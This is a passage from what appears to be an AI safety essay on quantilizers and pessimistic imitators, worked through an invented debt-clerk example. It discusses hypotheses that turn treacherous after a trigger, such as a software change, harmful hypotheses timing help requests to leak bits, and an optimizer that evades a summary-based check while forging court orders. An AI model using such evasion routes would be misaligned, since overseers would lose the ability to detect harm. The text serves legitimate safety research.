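| *Bayesian imitator* | | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 | |
| *Pessimistic imitator* | | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The imitator always keeps the top hypothesis, here the honest clerk. It keeps the occasional forger because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. It drops the habitual forger because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The lowest probabilities in each column of the two remaining rows are 0.6, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 0.7, so the imitator asks with probability 0.3.

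A larger α makes the imitator less cautious. At α = 0.4 it keeps only the honest clerk and never asks. At α = 0.05 it keeps all three hypotheses, which have no action in common, so it always asks. It can't keep more than 1/α hypotheses, because the nth-ranked hypothesis has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n.

The same rule handles the hypothesis of a clerk who starts forging orders when the office changes its software. This hypothesis has about a millionth of the honest clerk's weight, and the imitator doesn't forge an order whether α is well above or well below a millionth. If α is well above, the imitator drops the forger and keeps writing ordinary letters after the change. If α is well below, it keeps the forger. On the day of the change, the two hypotheses then agree on no letter, so the imitator asks the real clerk. He writes an ordinary letter, which rules out the forger.

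A pessimistic imitator would commit forgery if every hypothesis it kept predicted forgery. The method's safety therefore depends on keeping at least one good hypothesis in the set.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses and has prior weight w. They prove that the true demonstrator then stays in the kept set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this probability is at least 99 percent.

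A betting argument limits the probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the set. Its weight can fall from w to below α only if the average of all the hypotheses fits the demonstrator's record better than it does by a factor of more than w/α. That factor changes like the money of a gambler who bets against the true hypothesis at fair odds. However long he plays, the probability that he ever multiplies his stake by k is at most 1/k, so the probability that the weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. While the weight is at least α, the true hypothesis stays in the set, because the test compares its weight with α times a combined weight that is never more than one.

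As long as the truth is in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, because a minimum can't exceed any of its terms. The actions the demonstrator takes when asked add to that probability. If the demonstrator is the honest clerk, the imitator offers instalments on its own 10 percent of the time and asks 30 percent of the time. The clerk offers instalments in a tenth of the cases where it is asked, which adds 3 percentage points and brings the total to 13 percent, compared with the clerk's own 10 percent. In general, the total is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's probability, where θ is the chance of asking, so an action the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero.

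An imitator that always asked would meet these conditions trivially, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit the asking. They prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over every step of an infinite run, has a finite expected total. The power is a cube because the imitator learns only when it asks. Its hypotheses' disagreement about the actions it observes has a finite sum of squares, and the probability of observing an action adds a third factor.

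The imitator may keep asking forever, though less and less often. If its chance of asking on the nth letter were 1/√n, the cubes of those chances would sum to about 2.6 over all letters, but it would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million.

The bound itself is extremely loose. For a set A of possible actions it is

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent makes them at random with probabilities that suit the client. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the hypotheses have equal prior weights, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent an average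 of 487 times, on about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

Their last theorem limits the probability of a bad event over a whole run, given how unlikely the event would be if the demonstrator took every action. It requires that customers respond to a letter in the same way whoever wrote it. The limit is informative only if it is below 1, which for the travel agent requires the demonstrator's own probability of the event to be below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorem therefore gives no useful figure for harm that a clerk does once in 10,000 letters, or even once in a trillion. It is useful mainly as proof that an event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability under the demonstrator does.

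### A KL limit to the minimum

Cohen and colleagues, after showing that a KL budget relative to a Bayesian imitator constrains an agent very little, propose the pessimistic imitator as the base. Write H(a) for the probability that the demonstrator takes a sequence of actions a, and ν(a) for the probability that the pessimistic imitator takes it without asking. While the truth is in the kept set, ν(a) ≤ H(a). Replacing H(a) by ν(a) in a denominator can only make a fraction larger, so for any agent π,

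KL(π‖ν) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/H(a)) = KL(π‖H).

An agent that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the demonstrator. For one letter in the example, an agent that always sends reminders has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the imitator and 0.11 from the honest clerk. An agent that sometimes forges court orders has an infinite divergence from both. Twins can no longer bring a high-scoring plan within the budget, because each one can only lower ν.

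The proof restores the protection that a limit relative to the clerk himself would give, but that protection is incomplete. If the real clerk forges an order once in 10,000 letters, an agent with a budget of 14 bits can forge one with certainty. The result is strongest for things the demonstrator would never do.

In the example, the imitator's probabilities for acting add up to 0.7, so an agent that always acts diverges from the imitator by at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, on that letter. Twenty-eight such letters would use up a budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer refuse to act, and ideally a human then acts in its place. They suggest scoring a run that ends in refusal as zero, which encourages the optimizer to act whenever its budget allows.

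They sum up the change as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A limit relative to a Bayesian imitator amounts to the first rule, but it excludes only actions that the imitator is sure the person wouldn't take. The second rule also excludes actions that the person might never take.

### Quantilizing over the minimum

Cohen and colleagues prove their result for KL limits. The version for quantilizers below is a derivation from the same inequality.

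Add asking to the list of actions, with probability θ, and rank it below every letter. The base's probabilities then add up to one again. A q-quantilizer gives each letter a probability of at most ν(a)/q, which is at most H(a)/q while the truth is in the set. The original proof then gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer's own letters ≤ (expected hidden cost of the human)/q.

This is the original bound with the careful human as the base again, so the clerk's figure of 0.001 at q = 0.1 holds again. Letters that the clerk writes when asked can add at most 0.0001. The true model may also have dropped out of the set, which adds at most α/w times the largest possible cost. The factor 1/q doesn't multiply this last term, because whether the true model is in the set depends on the record and not on which letter the quantilizer picks.

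A designer who wants a base that always acts might rescale the imitator's probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example, this means dividing them by 0.7, so a letter can become 1.43 times as likely as under the demonstrator, and the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.00143. Over ten letters, rescaling can multiply the probability of a sequence by 35. The bound weakens most in new situations, where the hypotheses disagree most. If they agree on only a thousandth of the probability, rescaling multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by 1,000.

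A program can easily rescale the base by accident. Suppose it draws ten samples from the imitator and keeps the highest-scoring letter. If some samples are requests for help, the program can ignore them and choose among the rest without making any letter more than ten times as likely as under the demonstrator. But if it keeps drawing until it has ten letters, it rescales the base.

A quantilizer also needs less help than the imitator. At q = 0.1, the example has enough agreed probability to fill the top tenth, so the quantilizer never requests help, while the imitator requests it 30 percent of the time. The quantilizer requests help only if the kept hypotheses agree on less than q of the probability. But it learns about the clerk only through these requests, so its uncertainty about him may persist for years. The theorem on how quickly requests die out doesn't cover the quantilizer.

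### How much asking is too much?

The loose bounds would matter less if the true hypothesis had a large prior weight. But according to a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the pessimistic imitator, the weight of a correct hypothesis about a person is probably below 2^(−10¹⁴). Since α has to be smaller than that weight, the imitator would have to consider unimaginably many hypotheses.

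Cohen, Hutter and Nanda answer this worry informally. Designers can first show the imitator many of the demonstrator's actions and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. If models holding half the rivals' remaining weight mispredict each letter, the true model's weight nearly doubles with each letter while it is small, and 40 letters can raise it a trillionfold. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the argument fails if the rivals almost always agree with the true model and err one at a time.

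The commenter had constructed such a case. Suppose there are 100 equally plausible hypotheses about a clerk who always acts predictably, and only one is correct. The imitator faces 100 dangerous decisions, and at each one 99 hypotheses predict the same action and one predicts another. The majority is right in 99 of the decisions. In the remaining one, the 99 wrong hypotheses all predict the same catastrophe, and the one that disagrees is correct. The imitator can't tell the decisions apart, so it has to ask every time. In general, the number of requests grows as 1/w.

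The post's author agreed that the number could be no better than this and that his proven bound was worse. But he found the case preposterous as a picture of the real world, where a single paragraph of observed text would refute at least half of the hypotheses weighted above the true one. He expected the number of requests to grow slowly at first, and later to depend on the weight of hypotheses that wait for a good moment to betray, relative to the weight of the correct one.

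Another commenter sketched a rule for asking for help less often. It applies to yes-or-no decisions by a predictable person, and assumes that the harmful hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most ε and the truth a weight of at least δ. The predictor answers by itself if nothing supports the other answer, or if the hypotheses for one answer outweigh those for the other by more than ε, since the harmful ones can't account for a difference that large. Otherwise it asks for help. The number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, which is fewer than 20 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. The first commenter accepted the argument but gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, in which case the rule doesn't help.

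### Costs in human time and ability

Someone has to be available to answer the imitator's requests, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may be a significant drawback, and the requests will come at inconvenient times. If α is one in a trillion and the true model of the clerk holds most of the weight, the imitator keeps considering any variation on that model that takes fewer than about 40 extra bits to describe. These include variations in which the clerk starts behaving differently when the court renames its forms, or at letter 1,048,576. Each such occasion can prompt a request, even if nothing relevant has changed. One ordinary letter from the real clerk is usually enough to rule out the variation, but a system that has to act within seconds can't wait for one.

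A person who has just been called in may also act worse than one who has been working all along. In the discussion below *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, abramdemski (2021) raised the case of a driver who is sipping a drink when the autopilot hands over control. Cohen replied that an imitator learns whatever the person does after taking over, so if a driver called at the last moment would crash, the imitator will crash too. He proposed warning the driver a few steps ahead, so that the imitator learns from attentive driving. A debt clerk would similarly need time to read the earlier letters in a case.

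abramdemski also saw the request itself as an opening, since a harmful hypothesis could choose the moment when the imitator calls a person. Cohen pointed out that a hypothesis can do this only once, because its wrong prediction then removes it. Choosing one moment out of a million sends about 20 bits, which he did not think could cause a disaster.

The method also limits capability. A quantilizer over the pessimistic imitator can give a brilliant letter at most 1/q times the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns it. Cohen and colleagues describe their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not to the best possible performance.

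The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses is probably never exactly true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call it infeasible in many contexts. They think an imitator would plausibly still be safe if its best approximation of the demonstrator rarely did anything bad, but they prove nothing about this case.

abramdemski described how it might fail. Suppose no hypothesis gets every detail of a person right, and each has made different lucky guesses. One good hypothesis knows about her feelings for flowers, and a harmful one knows about her feelings for butter. If butter becomes important in her life, the good hypothesis loses most of its weight and may drop out of the set. Over a long enough run, only harmful hypotheses might remain. Cohen replied that a thorough search should find good and harmful hypotheses with the same lucky guesses, so their relative weights are what matter. He agreed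 that a more frugal search might miss the good one.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Nobody can run the exact method, because it compares an enormous number of hypotheses before every action. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was an open question how to approximate the method, and that no state-of-the-art language model was trained this way. No such model seems to have appeared since.

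An obvious substitute for the kept set is an ensemble of a few networks trained separately on the same data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) follows common practice by using an ensemble in place of the full posterior, and describes it as capturing the posterior's modes, the separate clusters of hypotheses that fit the data well. The paper averages over the ensemble, partly because averaging is less pessimistic than planning for the worst case.

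Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes. Their proof requires at least one member that gives each harmful action no more probability than the demonstrator does. Suppose five networks have learned from the clerks' letters to write "I enclose the court's order", and each gives this sentence a 1 percent probability even when no order exists. The minimum is then also 1 percent, and because the networks agree, they don't ask for help. If letters with this false sentence score best, a 0.01-quantilizer sends one every time.

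Training more copies may not help. abramdemski argued that the same training procedure tends to give the same result, so a useful ensemble might have to be very large, and every extra member adds to the cost of training and running the system. Cohen thought extracting diverse hypotheses from a neural network was hard but perhaps tractable, and that a theoretical solution was a good place to start looking for a practical one.

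Agreement between models is a less reliable sign of correctness when they share errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four language models from different families on the same problems. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all four agreed on 85 percent of the problems, and 99.5 percent of those answers were correct. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, only 77 percent of the unanimous answers were correct. The paper attributes this ceiling on accuracy to shared errors.

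Agreement was less informative on medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) points out that a panel can agree because its members learned the same mistake from their training data. On MedQA, final agreement separated correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.512, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on how the agreement formed, such as who dissented and for how long, reached 0.696. These studies measure whether answers are right, which is only indirect evidence about rare harmful actions. But a quantilizer searches for high-scoring letters that every member allows, so it can exploit any harmful error the members share.

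### Asking when models disagree

Before the theory existed, robotics researchers were already using disagreement among imitators as a reason to ask the demonstrator for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite EnsembleDAgger (2019), which hands control back to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough, or when the imitator's action is too far from the demonstrator's. They also cite a 2021 method that keeps the human in control until the estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the request, so that people face fewer but longer interruptions. These experiments found that such imitators were safer or more robust, but they all took place in environments that, unlike a firm's relationship with a customer, can be restarted after a failure.

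The closest method for language models doesn't need a posterior. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume designers have k models and believe at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. The probability of accepting the output is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains.

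If s is 1 and the two models are the honest clerk and the occasional forger, the algorithm accepts a reminder 80 percent of the time (0.6/0.75), always accepts an offer of instalments and never accepts a forged order. A single round gives the same probabilities as the pessimistic imitator: 0.6 for a reminder, 0.1 for an offer of instalments and 0 for a forged order, with a 0.3 chance of abstaining. Allowing a second round cuts the chance of abstaining to 0.09.

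Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever counts as unsafe. By the derivation above, quantilizing over the result with s = 1 gives an expected hidden cost of at most R/q times that of the safest model. This replaces the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses with a weaker one, that at least one model does little harm on the prompt in question. If one is as careful as the clerk, the bound at q = 0.1 and R = 1 is 0.001, the same as his. With s = 1, however, a single hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain every time.

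In practice, even harmless models may overlap very little, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir call a crucial limitation. Their experiments covered synthetic distributions and image generation. Suppose two good models of a clerk agree on 99 percent of the probability for each word. An imitator that gives each word the lower of the two models' probabilities will ask at least once in about 95 percent of 300-word letters. The models disagree because the careful clerk's wording varies, and a quantilizer needs that variation to have something to select from.

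*Defense via Consensus* (2026) had this problem when it used similar rules to train one model on the outputs of others without passing on hidden traits. Taking the minimum of two reference models led to abstaining on far more test prompts than taking the middle value among the two references and a base model. But the middle value is a weaker safeguard. If the base model gave a forged order a probability of 0.1, and the two references, an honest clerk and an occasional forger, gave it 0 and 0.3, the middle value would be 0.1 and the minimum would be 0.

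Another attempt to reduce abstention gives up more safety. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes an algorithm that keeps its rejected outputs. In one version, if every round fails, the algorithm flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of them. With the honest clerk and the occasional forger as the two models, s = 1 and a single round, this version would send a forged order 7.5 percent of the time.

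All these methods inherit the behaviour of whatever the models imitate. If every model in an ensemble learned from web documents, the demonstrator is the web, and a perfect pessimistic imitator of the three-author mixture would be no safer a base than the mixture itself. Taking the minimum only protects against uncertainty about what the demonstrators would do, so designers still have to choose demonstrators whose behaviour they want.

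## Can prompts, labelled data or real demonstrations bring the base closer to a careful human?

Designers can choose whom a pretrained model imitates by describing the person in a prompt, labelling the training documents, or recording trusted people at work. Three separate faults may need fixing. The model may continue the wrong kind of document, such as a story. It may write the right kind of document as the wrong author, such as a careless clerk. Or it may have no basis for predicting what a careful clerk would do in a new situation.

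### A prompt is evidence about the author

A prompt is the easiest remedy to apply and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* puts a description of a good person in the prompt. This gives more weight to whichever authors tend to write such descriptions, and they may not be good people themselves.

Suppose the firm adds the line "The writer is a careful and honest clerk" to its invoice prompt. In this invented example, the line appears in 1 in 1,000 documents by careful clerks and just as often in those by careless clerks, who don't think of themselves as careless. Novelists introduce characters this way more often, perhaps in 1 story in 200. The weight of the story about the ruthless collector in the three-author mixture then rises from 1 percent to almost 5 percent, and the expected harm rises from 0.0025 to 0.010.

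The firm's letterhead, an account number and the earlier correspondence work better, although none of them describes the clerk's character. If both kinds of clerk produce these details equally often and the story includes them a hundredth as often, the expected harm falls to about 0.0005. Most of the remaining harm comes from the careless clerk, who uses the same letterhead. The prompt has to contain careful work to reduce his weight. Suppose the correspondence includes five faultless letters by the same clerk, and that careful clerks write faultless letters 98 percent of the time and careless clerks 70 percent of the time. The expected harm is then about 0.0002, twice the careful clerk's.

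These figures assume that the model updates on evidence by Bayes' rule. The real effect of a prompt may be much smaller, since Binz and colleagues found that interview-style descriptions of participants barely changed models' predictions of the participants' behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues would give the model much more evidence that a textbook is not a parody. They would show it the book's web page on several dates, news reports about the book, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who vouch for its contents. They also suggest that developers insert each document's true date and web address at random points in the training text, so that a designer could begin a prompt with the address of a trusted site. The model might still give some probability to that date or address being false, so they want developers to commit to using only genuine metadata in training.

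Adding evidence has a drawback, because the more remarkable the described document is, the more likely it is that somebody invented it to get an answer from a model. A model that infers this may continue with more prompt text. Designers could train a second model to reject prompts that look invented, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would fool a capable predictor, because some facts are easier to check than to fake. For example, a model that has learned how a court numbers its cases might detect an impossible number. The researchers put more hope in a model that detects that the prompt is invented and still predicts what would follow if it were genuine. They think developers will have to solve this problem anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

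Even a perfect prompt only selects among behaviours the model has learned. If no training document shows what careful clerks do after the office changes its software, the model has to extrapolate, even if the prompt makes clear that the author is careful.

### Labels in the training data

Developers can also use conditional training, in which they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each piece of training text, based on an automatic scorer's rating. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and people who use it begin each output with the "good" marker.

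*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the scores. The models had 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and learned from 3.32 billion tokens. In one test, a classifier estimated how likely each training sentence was to be offensive. The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each trained model and scored them with the same classifier. The average score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training.

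Removing the badly scored documents also worked well, but in two of the three tasks it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, a much more capable model. Korbak and colleagues used this distance to measure lost ability. Conditional training mostly kept the ability that ordinary pretraining gives, though the model was worse at writing working code. Its samples were also somewhat less varied, which would give a quantilizer less to choose from.

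The labels helped most when they were used from the start of training. Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had already seen half or nine-tenths of the data and used labels only for the rest. On a test of whether models leak personal information, these models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, against 0.0013 for the model trained with labels throughout.

If the firm could reduce its model's harmful letters by the same factor as the offensive text, the mixture's expected harm would fall from 0.0025 to about 0.0002. But a classifier can recognise rudeness, and a forged court order may be polite. The scorer would mark it "good", and the model would learn that good letters include forgeries. Labels therefore do little about the harms for which designers wanted quantilization, because nobody knows how to score them.

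The test also provides little evidence about rare outputs. Korbak and colleagues sampled with settings that favour likely words and exclude the least likely ones, whereas a quantilizer may select outputs that the base rarely produces. When they had another language model write prompts to provoke bad outputs, the labelled models did much better than ordinary ones. But the labelled models' scores kept getting worse over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

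Labels could record who wrote a text instead of how good it is. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that a model learns never to predict an AI author. They warn that a few AI documents that slip through would teach the model that AI authors exist, and that developers can't control precisely what a model infers from the missing text. A powerful AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted, so text written by humans might still reflect the AI's intentions.

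More recently, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used a strong post-trained model as an editor and judge during pretraining. The training program splits documents into 128-token chunks. The strong model can rewrite the next chunk to make it safer or better, and it judges the original, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts. The new model then learns to produce chunks like those judged best. It learns to steer away from unsafe openings because they stay in the data instead of being deleted.

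Tan and colleagues tested their method by continuing the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They report relative improvements over standard pretraining of 18.5 percent in safety and 36.2 percent in factuality. The factuality result is relevant to invented court orders because the factuality judge compares the model's text with what a person actually wrote. But the method weakens the link to human conduct that quantilization relies on, because the new model predicts text that another AI wrote or approved. The designers therefore need evidence that this AI is a careful judge, which clerks' records can't provide.

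### Recording people at the task

The most direct remedy is to record careful people doing the job instead of using documents. Carey did this for three simulated tasks where he could measure both the proxy score and the true score.

In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and should reach the finish as quickly as possible, but the proxy score rewards it for being far to the right. Hopper is a one-legged robot that should travel far without falling, and the proxy is its average forward lean. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which leaves out a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between the upper-right bumpers, where it can earn points indefinitely.

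Carey ranked whole recorded runs by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to copy the people in those runs. He compared the result with a network that copied all the runs and with an agent that maximized the proxy by reinforcement learning.

| Task | Recorded human runs | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
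| Hopper | About 3,800 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball between the bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines. It beat the maximizer every time, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Hidden effects in that task could be good or bad, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Quantilization probably worked there because people who leaned further forward also tended to travel further. The proxy was a good guide within the range of human behaviour, and the quantilizer stayed within that range.

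The small size of the top fraction may explain some of the disappointing results. At q = 0.01 a quantilizer learns from about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and four games are too few for a network to learn much pinball. Carey's Hopper agents also took the average of the movements the network predicted for each joint instead of sampling one. If the predictions were split evenly between pushing forwards and backwards, the agent would do neither. Possibly no person had moved that way, and the cap on likelihood doesn't cover averaged movements.

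Still, Carey's order, which selects among real human runs before training the imitator, has a safety advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. The selected runs have an expected hidden cost of at most the human's divided by q, and imitation adds its error only once. If designers select among the imitator's samples instead, selection can favour the imitator's own mistakes, and the distance bound divides the whole error by q. Suppose q = 0.1, the clerk's cost is 0.0001, the largest cost is 1, and the imitator is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of what it copies. The bound is then about 0.011 for selecting first and 0.10 for selecting last. But selecting first leaves the imitator only a tenth of the data, so its error will usually be larger.

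Real runs are also harder to rank outside games. Each run of Hopper starts in much the same position, so a high score reflects how the person played. But an invoice may get paid quickly because the customer was about to pay anyway. The firm would have to compare letters sent to similar customers, which divides its records into smaller groups.

Real demonstrations take time to produce. Carey and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in around four hours, or about four seconds each. A clerk who needs ten minutes for a letter would take more than 600 hours to write as many. Even a large file may hold only a few examples of rare situations, such as a customer's death.

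A firm with a small file could use it to fine-tune a pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues treat fine-tuning as another kind of conditioning, one that can use far more evidence than fits in a prompt. Suppose each letter in the file is 10 percent likelier to come from a careful clerk than from the story. If fine-tuning works as they hope, 100 letters multiply the odds against the story by about 14,000. Careful and careless clerks write much more alike. If each letter is only 1 percent likelier to come from the careful clerk than from the careless one, 100 letters multiply the odds in his favour by 2.7, and 1,000 letters multiply them by about 21,000. No file from before the software change can rule out a clerk who would forge orders after it, so the imitator would still have to ask for help.

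Hubinger and colleagues are less comfortable with fine-tuning on examples that someone selected for a purpose, because ordinary document collection would not produce such a set. This is a reason to include all the careful clerks' letters, not only those that brought in money. It also counts against Carey's method if the imitator is a pretrained model, because his training data was selected in this way.

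### Is a conditioned predictor better than an imitator?

Hubinger and colleagues defend conditioning as an alternative to imitation learning. They accept that imitation has many of the same safety benefits, since both methods aim to produce only what safe humans would. But they see no reason to expect an imitator to be more capable than the people it learned from. With a predictor, designers can set up conditions under which people more capable than any in its training data would probably exist. They therefore think that predicting humans could be just as safe as imitating them and substantially more capable, up to the limit of what any conceivable human could do.

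The claim about safety is the weaker of the two. An imitator's demonstrators are real people, so the firm can check their letters, customers and any complaints, whereas the author that a prompt selects is only the model's inference. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the predicted people don't exist, nobody can compare the prediction with what they did, so a deceptive model would have more freedom to give false answers. Rougher checks are possible, such as whether predicted events unfold in the usual way, but these couldn't reveal one forged order in 10,000 letters.

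The extra ability also lies beyond the firm's records, which don't cover an imaginary clerk far better than any it has employed.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that imitation could far exceed unaided human ability, because the demonstrators can themselves use AI systems. He leaves open whether this approach can make full use of what AI systems can do. It would also require a new safety record for people using these tools, because they may behave differently when they delegate part of the work.

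Careful clerks already handle overdue invoices well enough, so the firm has little to gain from the more capable method. The argument for conditioning is strongest for tasks such as curing cancer, where nobody can demonstrate success, but designers are also least able to check the author on those tasks.

### Demonstrations that a machine can copy

Recording a careful person helps only if the model can do what the person does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person takes about three seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5 percent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the person does. By many natural measures, its best imitation is to fail every time. Always failing has a KL divergence from the person of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats,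 while slow success has an infinite divergence because the person never takes ten seconds. A quantilizer with this base could choose only among collapsed piles.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person should adapt as well. The training is a game for three players:

- The person always completes the task, but tries to do it as the AI would.
- The AI tries to pass for the person.
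- A second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell them apart.

Under Christiano's scheme, the person would learn to stack blocks slowly, and the robot could then copy a success. In a video game where the AI can't learn to collect a star, the evaluator might treat every player who collects one as human. An AI that chased stars to fool the evaluator could end up with very few points. Under the scheme, the person stops collecting stars, so the evaluator has to find another difference between the person and the AI.

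Unlike the other remedies, this could stop the model from inventing court orders when it copies clerks who knew of real ones. In the game, the evaluator would learn that letters with correct facts from outside the file come from the clerk. To avoid being identified, the clerk would have to write only from the file or add the missing facts to it. The model would then no longer have examples that it can copy only by making things up.

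Christiano also likes that the game rewards neither AI for consequences in the world. Only the person is trying to achieve the task, which he thinks makes a deliberately engineered catastrophe much less likely.

The method can produce only what the person and the AI can both do in the same way. In Christiano's example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, they have no shared way of moving. The person also has to understand what the evaluator is looking for, and may need AI help to do so. Playing the game for every decision would take a lot of labour, so Christiano suggests letting the AI act alone most of the time. Occasionally, at random or when another system flags a possible error, the AI's action would be paused before it takes effect. The person would then choose an action without seeing the AI's, and the evaluator would guess which action was whose.

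When people adapt their writing for a machine to copy, the adapted writer becomes the careful human whose expected harm appears in the quantilization bound. The firm knows how much harm its clerks do when they write normally, but it would have to find out again how much they do when they write for the machine.

### Comparing summaries with the record

Designers can also leave the base as it is and change how they measure an agent's distance from it. One reader of Cohen and colleagues' work suggested penalizing text whose summary looks abnormal. This helps only if designers compare the agent's summaries with the clerks' records rather than with the imitator's output.

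Designers can calculate this comparison even though the clerks' file doesn't show how probable any particular letter is. If the summary records only whether a letter threatens legal action, and 200 of the file's 10,000 letters do, then 2 percent is a usable estimate of the probability of a threat.

If the optimizer copies the clerk who forges a court order for every customer after the software change, its divergence from the Bayesian imitator is about 20 bits, or 14 nats, on the first letter and almost nothing afterwards. The record, by contrast, doesn't change with the agent's behaviour, so every threat has a divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, and 100 letters add up to about 390 nats. The summary makes the forger detectable even though nobody has checked whether any order is genuine.

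An agent could still avoid detection by threatening only 2 percent of customers and forging the court order each time. Its summary would then match the clerks' exactly, but its expected harm would be 0.02, which is 200 times theirs. Designers could check each order against the court's register, but only if they had thought of forgery.

The reader who made the suggestion expected exploits to look strange in summary and good behaviour to look normal, but said this would need testing. Good behaviour may not always look normal. If a recession doubled the number of customers who refuse to pay, careful clerks would threaten legal action more often, and a penalty based on the old records would discourage the agent from doing the same.
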